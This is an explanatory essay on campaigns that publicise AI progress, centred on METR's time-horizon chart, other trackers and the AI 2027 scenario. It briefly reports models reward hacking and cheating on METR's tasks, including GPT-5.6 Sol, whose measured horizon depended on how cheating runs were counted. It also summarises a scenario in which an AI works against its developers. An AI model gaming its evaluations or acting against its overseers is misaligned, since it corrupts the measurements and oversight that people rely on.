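# Public campaigns to show how fast AI is advancing, and whether they change the attention of policymakers and voters

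## What these campaigns are and how they are meant to work

Public campaigns about AI progress try to give citizens and governments the same current account of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. Research groups, university institutes and advocacy organisations run them. Some publish a chart or a yearly report, some write scenarios of the coming years, and some visit legislators in their offices. The campaigns aim to create a shared picture, meaning a public account of AI progress that many people see and know that others see.

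Such an account is hard to make, partly because the people who have the figures often have something to gain from them. In *How do governments track and understand AI*, a Stanford HAI interview that followed a workshop on measuring AI, Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International said that policymakers need good information, and warned that anyone lobbying for a bigger public budget has a reason to pick the figures that help their case. One way to address this is to use a measure that everyone can inspect.

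AI literacy teaching is related to these campaigns but has a different aim. It teaches people skills, such as how to use a chatbot and check its output, and a good lesson stays useful for years. A campaign has to keep publishing because an account of AI progress can go out of date within months. Product marketing also spreads the news that AI is advancing, but a company's launch announcement covers the company's own product and is meant to sell it. Protesters press a demand, and a march can succeed even if onlookers learn nothing about the technology.

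Campaigns to inform people about AI progress are hard to separate cleanly from marketing and advocacy. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a paper on how organisations talk about AI in public, argues that firms under competitive pressure may amplify concern about AI risk to look like leaders on safety. Academics and non-profit groups may lose credibility if they exaggerate, which gives them a reason for restraint, but many campaigners also have goals of their own. ControlAI, an advocacy group, explains the risks of AI to legislators and also asks them to support a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. A workable test is whether outsiders can check the account of progress and whether its makers would still publish it if they disliked the results.

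### Five forms

- A recurring indicator is a measure of AI progress that someone publishes again and again by the same method. The research organisation METR, for example, keeps a chart of time horizons: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.
- A periodic assessment report gathers many measures into one volume at regular intervals, as Stanford's yearly AI Index does.
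- An expert panel answers questions about AI in repeated rounds, as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does.
- A dated scenario is a detailed story of how AI might develop that ties events to particular months or years. *AI 2027* is a well-known example.
- Direct briefing and mass-media outreach carry the account to its audience in person or through the press, film and video, as ControlAI does when it meets members of the UK Parliament.

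The interest in policy goes back to early trackers of AI progress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, launched a public collection of AI test results because there was no good single place to look up the state of the art. It wanted to know which types of AI it needed to engage with on legal, political and technical safety issues.

Some recurring measures instead track how people experience AI. In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, Jackson describes a survey, repeated every two months in many countries, with questions such as whether respondents notice AI systems around them and whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation. The answers can stay the same while models improve quickly because, as Jackson notes, much AI is hidden inside other products.

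### The causal chain

Campaigners rarely write out their whole theory, but most of it fits a chain of six stages: exposure to the account, belief about progress, concern, salience, policymaker attention, and policy. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about AI. Salience is how high they rank AI among the issues they care about or vote on. Policymaker attention is the time and public action that officials and legislators give to the issue, such as meetings, speeches, hearings and bills. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which the media, the public and government take up some issues and not others.

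People can see a campaign's message without believing it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points to exponential growth bias, the common tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. If a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every six months, it reaches sixteen hours after two years. A reader who sees it rise from one hour to two, and assumes it will keep gaining an hour every six months, expects only five. On this account, a scenario such as *AI 2027* can get a burst of press coverage and still strike most readers as unrealistic.

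Believing that AI is advancing fast does not necessarily make people concerned either, because they may look forward to it. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). In that survey, 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and these optimists were more likely to be men and to be better off.

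The best-documented gap is between concern and salience. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about humans losing control of AI. But respondents to the June 2025 five-country survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings from experts, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that involved chatbots. Search counts are a rough measure of salience. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they use the data to argue for messages about jobs and children over extinction. Still, if they are right, news about human victims drew more public attention than three years of expert warnings did.

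Lawmakers then have to recognize that voters care about the issue, and they may misjudge this. The political scientists Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior staff in the US Congress and found that the staff systematically misjudged what their constituents thought. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares formal public consultations on AI risks and policy in Australia, Colombia and the United States, and concludes that much of what citizens said never made it into policy.

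Attention can also fail to lead to a decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is optimistic about where events are heading and treats rising alarm as a driver of state action, but it also warns that more concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily produce a matching shift in policy. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, an account by a ControlAI staff member, one British parliamentarian interrupts the explanation to object, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

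A campaign can do well at one stage and fail at the next. In an invented example, an institute shows a chart of AI progress to 1,000 voters in one constituency. After they see it, the number who believe that AI is advancing very fast rises from 300 to 600, the number who call themselves worried rises from 500 to 560, and the number who name AI as the issue that will decide their vote rises from 10 to 12. The institute can truthfully report that it doubled awareness, but the local member of parliament, who watches what decides votes, has only two more voters to consider.

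Direct briefings go straight to legislators, who can act without waiting for voters to care. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues for this approach on the grounds that good safety practices already exist but go unused because awareness is low. It estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues expect less from persuading elites alone. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions decide the outcome, which in the United States favours a technology industry with a strong lobby. The disagreement is over whether legislators who understand the problem will act against organised opposition when few of their voters are asking them to.

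### Common knowledge

The chain describes one person at a time, who sees a chart, changes her mind, and perhaps acts. Campaigners also rely on people learning what others know. Philosophers and game theorists call a fact mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students have each heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, the fact is common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

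A puzzle in the same article shows why announcing a fact that everyone already knows can change behaviour. Some people are eating spareribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces without knowing it. Everyone can see at least one messy face, so everyone knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner has sauce on her face and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner sees exactly one messy face, and reasons that if this other person were the only messy one, she would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. She did not, so the reasoner must be messy too. Both diners wipe their faces at the second ring, which they would not have done without the announcement.

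Legislators who believe that AI is advancing fast may still not act if they don't know that their colleagues believe it too. Suppose three legislators are each willing to sponsor a bill on AI only if the other two join, because a lone sponsor looks eccentric. An adviser shows each of them METR's chart in private. All three now believe that progress is fast, but none of them acts, because each assumes the other two haven't seen the chart. If the adviser then presents it at a hearing all three attend, nobody's opinion of AI has to change, but each legislator now knows that the others have seen the chart and know that she has too. She can therefore raise the bill with them without first having to show that the subject is worth discussing.

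Campaigners also collect signatures, because people who see a chart may not agree to act on it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in 2023, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of its aims, according to its introduction, is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes a preamble with almost the same wording from a later statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The signatories of that statement, which the institute presented in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can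 be done safely and strong public support. ControlAI likewise treats a parliamentarian's public signature as a signal to other parliamentarians.

Research on climate policy offers evidence that beliefs about other people's beliefs matter in politics. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys of the public in the United States and China and of American political and intellectual elites. In every group, people tended to assume that others shared their views, and most respondents underestimated how many people supported climate action. When the researchers corrected those estimates in an experiment, support for climate policies rose. However, expressing support in a survey is very different from sponsoring a bill as a legislator. The result also suggests a risk for campaigners, because accurate numbers help only where people have guessed too low. If few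 legislators are in fact worried about AI, publicising the number gives a hesitant colleague another reason to stay quiet.

### The 2021 proposal for government monitoring

A government can also try to inform itself. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, one of the creators of the AI Index, was at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that companies develop and deploy AI faster than governments can follow, and that governments lack detailed, timely information about it. Facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised officials, although researchers had worked on the underlying techniques for years. Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy, but for AI they convened experts from time to time,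 which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard.

The proposal distinguishes measurement, gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, repeating the measurement so that changes become visible. Governments would do both for systems already in use and for new capabilities still in research. The proposal uses bias in facial recognition as its example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project audited commercial systems once and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results to be produced continuously. For research, they suggested tracking scores on standard tests, the number of publications, and the computing power used for training.

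They wanted the state to set the objectives and keep the core data, even where universities or contractors did part of the work, so that the results would fit real decisions and civil servants would gain expertise. They asked only for tests of what any customer could buy, not for access to company secrets. The work would begin with small pilot projects, each tied to a named policy need, because they saw an obvious risk that a measurement office would fail by having no connection to the officials who make the decisions.

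A public campaign tries to change what voters and legislators believe and how much they care. This plan would give officials better instruments whether or not anyone outside government was worried. The two overlap when governments publish results that buyers and journalists could use, such as rankings of the fairest systems.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of oversight, surprised lawmakers would pass hurried and imprecise laws, and others would fill the information gap, most likely privately funded bodies with narrow commercial aims. Governments have since done part of what Whittlestone and Clark asked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that by the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, a group of countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Outsiders have also stepped in to provide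 information, as predicted, but METR, whose chart is among the best known, is a non-profit organisation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised experiment is the strongest test of cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that sees a message or a group that doesn't, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would explain must come from the message. These experiments suit the early part of the chain, from exposure to belief and concern. They rarely show whether people would have looked at the message outside the survey, or whether the effect lasts until an election. Participants also usually read the message alone, so the experiments miss most of what common knowledge might add.

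Repeating the same poll question every year with a new sample is the natural way to track concern and salience across a whole country. But it is hard to show that a campaign caused a change in the results, because a new chart, a new model and a scandal can all appear in the same month. Poll series on AI are also short. Peskowitz and Law (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, named the lack of data over time as a main gap in the field.

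Campaigns keep their own records, such as meetings held, signatures gathered and audience responses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI that develops unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk. Their median estimate was 50% even before the event, whereas most of the general public consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, according to research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite.

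A citation in a government report, a speech or a bill shows that a chart reached someone close to a decision, which neither an experiment nor a poll of voters can show. It is harder to tell whether the chart changed the decision, since an official who has already settled on a policy may look for a figure to support it. Counting citations can also understate a campaign's influence, because a minister may read a scenario, take it seriously and never mention it in print.

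## How the recurring charts and reports on AI progress are made

The best-known recurring indicator of AI progress is METR's time-horizon chart. METR tests how much AI models can do on their own and what dangers could follow. Each point on the chart is one model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. METR published the first version in March 2025, and investors, officials and people who write scenarios with specific dates for future events have used it since.

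*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which measures tasks by the time a skilled person takes to do them. Kwa and colleagues chose this unit because it suits both weak and strong models. No single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, could compare GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with the models of 2025. Weak models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark. Once the best models all score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it can no longer show progress.

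### Timing people and models on the same tasks

The original set had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems in machine learning with a fixed length of eight hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

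METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR used only the successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes, although just 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timing.

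When several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), and the ordinary average is two and a half.

The models then attempt the same tasks. Each one works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, and software scored the results. On tasks with a graded score instead of a right answer, a model had to reach a threshold that represents human performance. METR staff now also check runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring system without doing the task.

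### From success rates to a time horizon

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

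Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 for each doubling of task length. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than an hour, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 12%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. It is 1.39 doublings shorter than an hour (1.39 is the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.2), or about 23 minutes.

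In this example, the 50% horizon is 2.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, which implies a slope of only about 0.6 per doubling. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon fails at 15-minute tasks 23% of the time and completes four-hour tasks equally often.

A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's web page for the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone who wants to hand a particular job to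 a model needs to know which of these groups the job resembles, and they can't learn that from the horizon.

### Working out the doubling time

METR measures the pace of progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon plotted against release date. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on this plot, and its slope gives the doubling time.

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That 3,300-fold increase is nearly 12 doublings in about 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. Kwa and colleagues used all the leading models and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The o3 model lay above the trend line, which suggested that progress might have sped up.

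By January 2026 there was more evidence of a faster pace. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a METR note that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. That is about 2.6 doublings, or one about every three and a half months, which is half the original doubling time.

A rate calculated over nine months is much less certain than one calculated over six years. The sixfold rise is roughly the increase from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes, to its Claude Opus 4.5, with about four hours and 49 minutes. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The doubling time over those nine months would be eight months if the low end were right and two months if the high end were right. These extremes overstate the uncertainty, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for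 AI raises the horizons of all models and leaves the ratio between them about the same, but nine months of data are still too few to establish whether the pace has doubled.

### The latest horizon, and whether the tasks can measure it

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated many of the horizons. The long-run doubling time was 196 days, close to the original estimate. The new set was soon too easy as well, and in February a progress report from METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) advised against taking the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

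The test set has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, there is hardly any data to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so its time horizon has to be extrapolated.

Cheating caused a further problem in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

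METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The chart can therefore give a figure for recent models again, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive, and the longest tasks in the earlier set already relied on estimates more often than the short ones did.

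A time horizon of one work week, or 40 hours, is long by the standards of recent forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The original paper extrapolated that horizons would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings. Starting from 40 hours at the end of 2026, horizons would reach 167 hours around mid-2027 if they doubled every 3.6 months, and around the beginning of 2028 at the original pace.

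Newsroom America's news summary *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time in the original chart as four months, but the headline figure was seven months, and four was a possible recent rate. Readers who compare four months with 3.6 will conclude that the pace has barely changed since 2025.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

According to METR, the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of the task, and models usually finish several times faster than people. Many people mistake the horizon for the number of hours a model can work unattended. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any eight-hour job. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure horizons at a 99% success rate, because it would need about 300 very different tasks in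 each band of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

Critics also object to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, which was the most relevant to the best models of 2025. If the horizon depended on these 14 alone, one more success would raise the success rate by seven percentage points and, with a slope of 0.6, lengthen the horizon by about 40%. METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, so the real effect is smaller, but still large enough to change which company appears to be ahead. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

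In reply, the METR note says that the team preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones, but acknowledges that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours had become a problem. It adds that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's horizon, and that there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, although individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

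The reply is less convincing for the recent speed-up. Errors in timing short tasks hardly affect a trend that runs from two seconds to several hours, but the newest points depend on the longest tasks, for which there are few human timings. The METR note accepts that if researchers consistently misjudged the lengths of those tasks, they could also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

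Statisticians have also questioned whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. The newsletter Understanding AI divided GPT-5's horizon of about three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and suggested that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". Such ratios are risky because difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's author had already recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks, and explained that METR kept the simple one partly so that outsiders could understand it.

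METR's time horizons also depend on whose time it counts. Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between seven and 24 minutes. METR advises readers to imagine a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. An eight-hour horizon is therefore less impressive than it sounds to someone thinking of an experienced colleague.

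A broader objection is that the tasks are mostly software work that a computer can score. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is adjusted to favour the ones that succeed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that this training works best where software can check the answer, as it can for all the tasks in METR's original set. The chart may therefore cover the kind of work in which AI improves fastest.

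METR has tested this in several ways. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The trends were again exponential. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

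The November 2026 update added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

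Records from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon for this work at roughly two hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. The agents also completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

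The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal work for the same models, and 41 times longer than those in Google's. These ratios are less certain than they look, because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and reconstructed their horizons from Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Company staff may also give agents some impossible tasks. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The simpler comparison at 50% success still shows a large gap between benchmark tasks and office work, and the chart alone is not enough to predict when AI will take over a job.

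### Other indicators and reports

Several other publications track AI progress regularly. Stanford's AI Index and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel cover much more than software tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score. The International AI Safety Report summarises scientific evidence for governments, and the Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects.

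| Publication | What it measures | Who makes it | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon chart | Length of task, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time | METR, a non-profit | Irregularly, as METR finishes new measurements |
| AI Index | Test scores, research, investment, laws, public opinion | Stanford University | Yearly |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability, combined from many benchmarks | Epoch AI, a research institute | As new models and scores come out |
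| International AI Safety Report | Evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | About 100 experts, with the backing of some 30 countries | Yearly, with shorter updates in between |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Forecasts by experts, skilled forecasters and the public | Forecasting Research Institute | In survey rounds, about once a month |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects that AI completes to a professional standard | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | As its makers test new AI agents |

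The AI Index mostly compiles other people's figures, such as benchmark results, counts of scientific papers, investment data and opinion polls. A lay reader can use it to compare countries or to see whether spending and regulation are growing along with capability. The 2025 edition, for example, reported that the best score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But the AI Index comes out only once a year. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between editions, so it is a poor source on what the newest models can do.

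Epoch AI builds its index with a method similar to METR's, but without the human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain how to "stitch" benchmarks together. Suppose an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard test. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so researchers can compare the old and new models even though they have no test in common. A statistical model does this for many AI models and benchmarks at once, and estimates a capability score for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark.

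The index can keep tracking progress after one benchmark saturates, because newer and harder ones take over, but its scores have no everyday meaning. A reader can learn which model is ahead and whether progress is speeding up, but not what a model with a given score can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but it warns that progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

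The International AI Safety Report reviews research instead of tracking a single number. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report describes what the evidence supports and where experts disagree, and it makes no policy recommendations. It is the best of these sources for finding out how well researchers have established a particular risk, such as AI helping someone to make a biological weapon.

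Its writers now publish shorter updates between the yearly editions because of the pace of progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about the work in Transformer, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of the information the models could provide about biological, chemical or similar weapons. The companies had not proved that the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out, an uncertainty that a chart of capabilities would not have shown.

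For its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy to forecast such things as benchmark scores, jobs and energy use by particular dates. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and members of the public answer the same questions. Because the institute runs repeated rounds, readers can see whether informed opinion is changing, and they can check who was right once a date has passed. The forecasts don't measure what AI does today, and a median forecast can hide wide disagreement among forecasters.

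The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring what most workers would want to know, which is whether AI can do their job. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, when METR's chart already gave the leading models a time horizon of more than two hours. Later models have scored many times higher. The index includes the visual work and human judging that METR's original tasks lacked, but it leaves out most of what an employee does with colleagues over months, and evaluators need time to examine every project.

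The Center for AI Safety, one of the two makers, also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but it published a first result that made AI look weak, which is some reassurance about its independence. METR's position is more complicated because it sometimes relies on AI companies for early access. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it worked without pay, had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Outsiders can check the public chart more easily because METR publishes its analysis code and data, but it keeps some tasks private so that companies can't train their models on them.

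## Dated scenarios and what happens when the dates move

A dated scenario describes, month by month, what the next few years of AI progress could bring. A chart that ends at the newest model leaves readers to work that out for themselves. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known example, describes AI going from clumsy assistant to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Their non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. About a million people visited the web page in the first few weeks, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and video adaptations have had millions of views. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it.

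### How AI 2027 was made

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly predicted, among other things, American limits on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the research institute RAND. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text to make it more readable.

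The team started from trends in computing power and AI capabilities. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames where players act as governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do next. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, and when they reached the end they discarded that draft and repeated the process.

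The dates rested partly on a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length the authors thought such work would require. The other estimated when AI would master a test of research engineering, then added time for the gaps between that test and the real job. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028, and the scenario has the superhuman coder arrive in March 2027. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong.

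The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Each generation of its models helps build the next. China steals one of them in early 2027, and that autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the people in charge keep using the model because they fear losing to China, and its successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they replace it with models whose reasoning humans can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group of people holds enormous power.

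Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were aiming for "predictive accuracy" and were not recommending the scenario. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

### The case for and against naming dates

The AI 2027 team's main argument for dated scenarios is that most claims about the future of AI are too vague to be useful. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Writing out each step forces the writer to consider how one development affects another. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to automate research has to decide what governments will do when they find out.

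Dates also let other people check the forecast. The blogger Taylor Lunt thought the scenario was far too fast and responded with his own predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025), including that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Readers can compare both sets of predictions with events, which they could not do with a warning that superintelligence might arrive "soon".

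Campaigners also expect people to remember a story better than a graph. The audience figures measure only visits and views, so they don't show what anyone remembered or believed a month later.

The first argument against dated scenarios is that every added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10). People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave higher estimates, although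 an invasion and a break together can't be more probable than a break alone.

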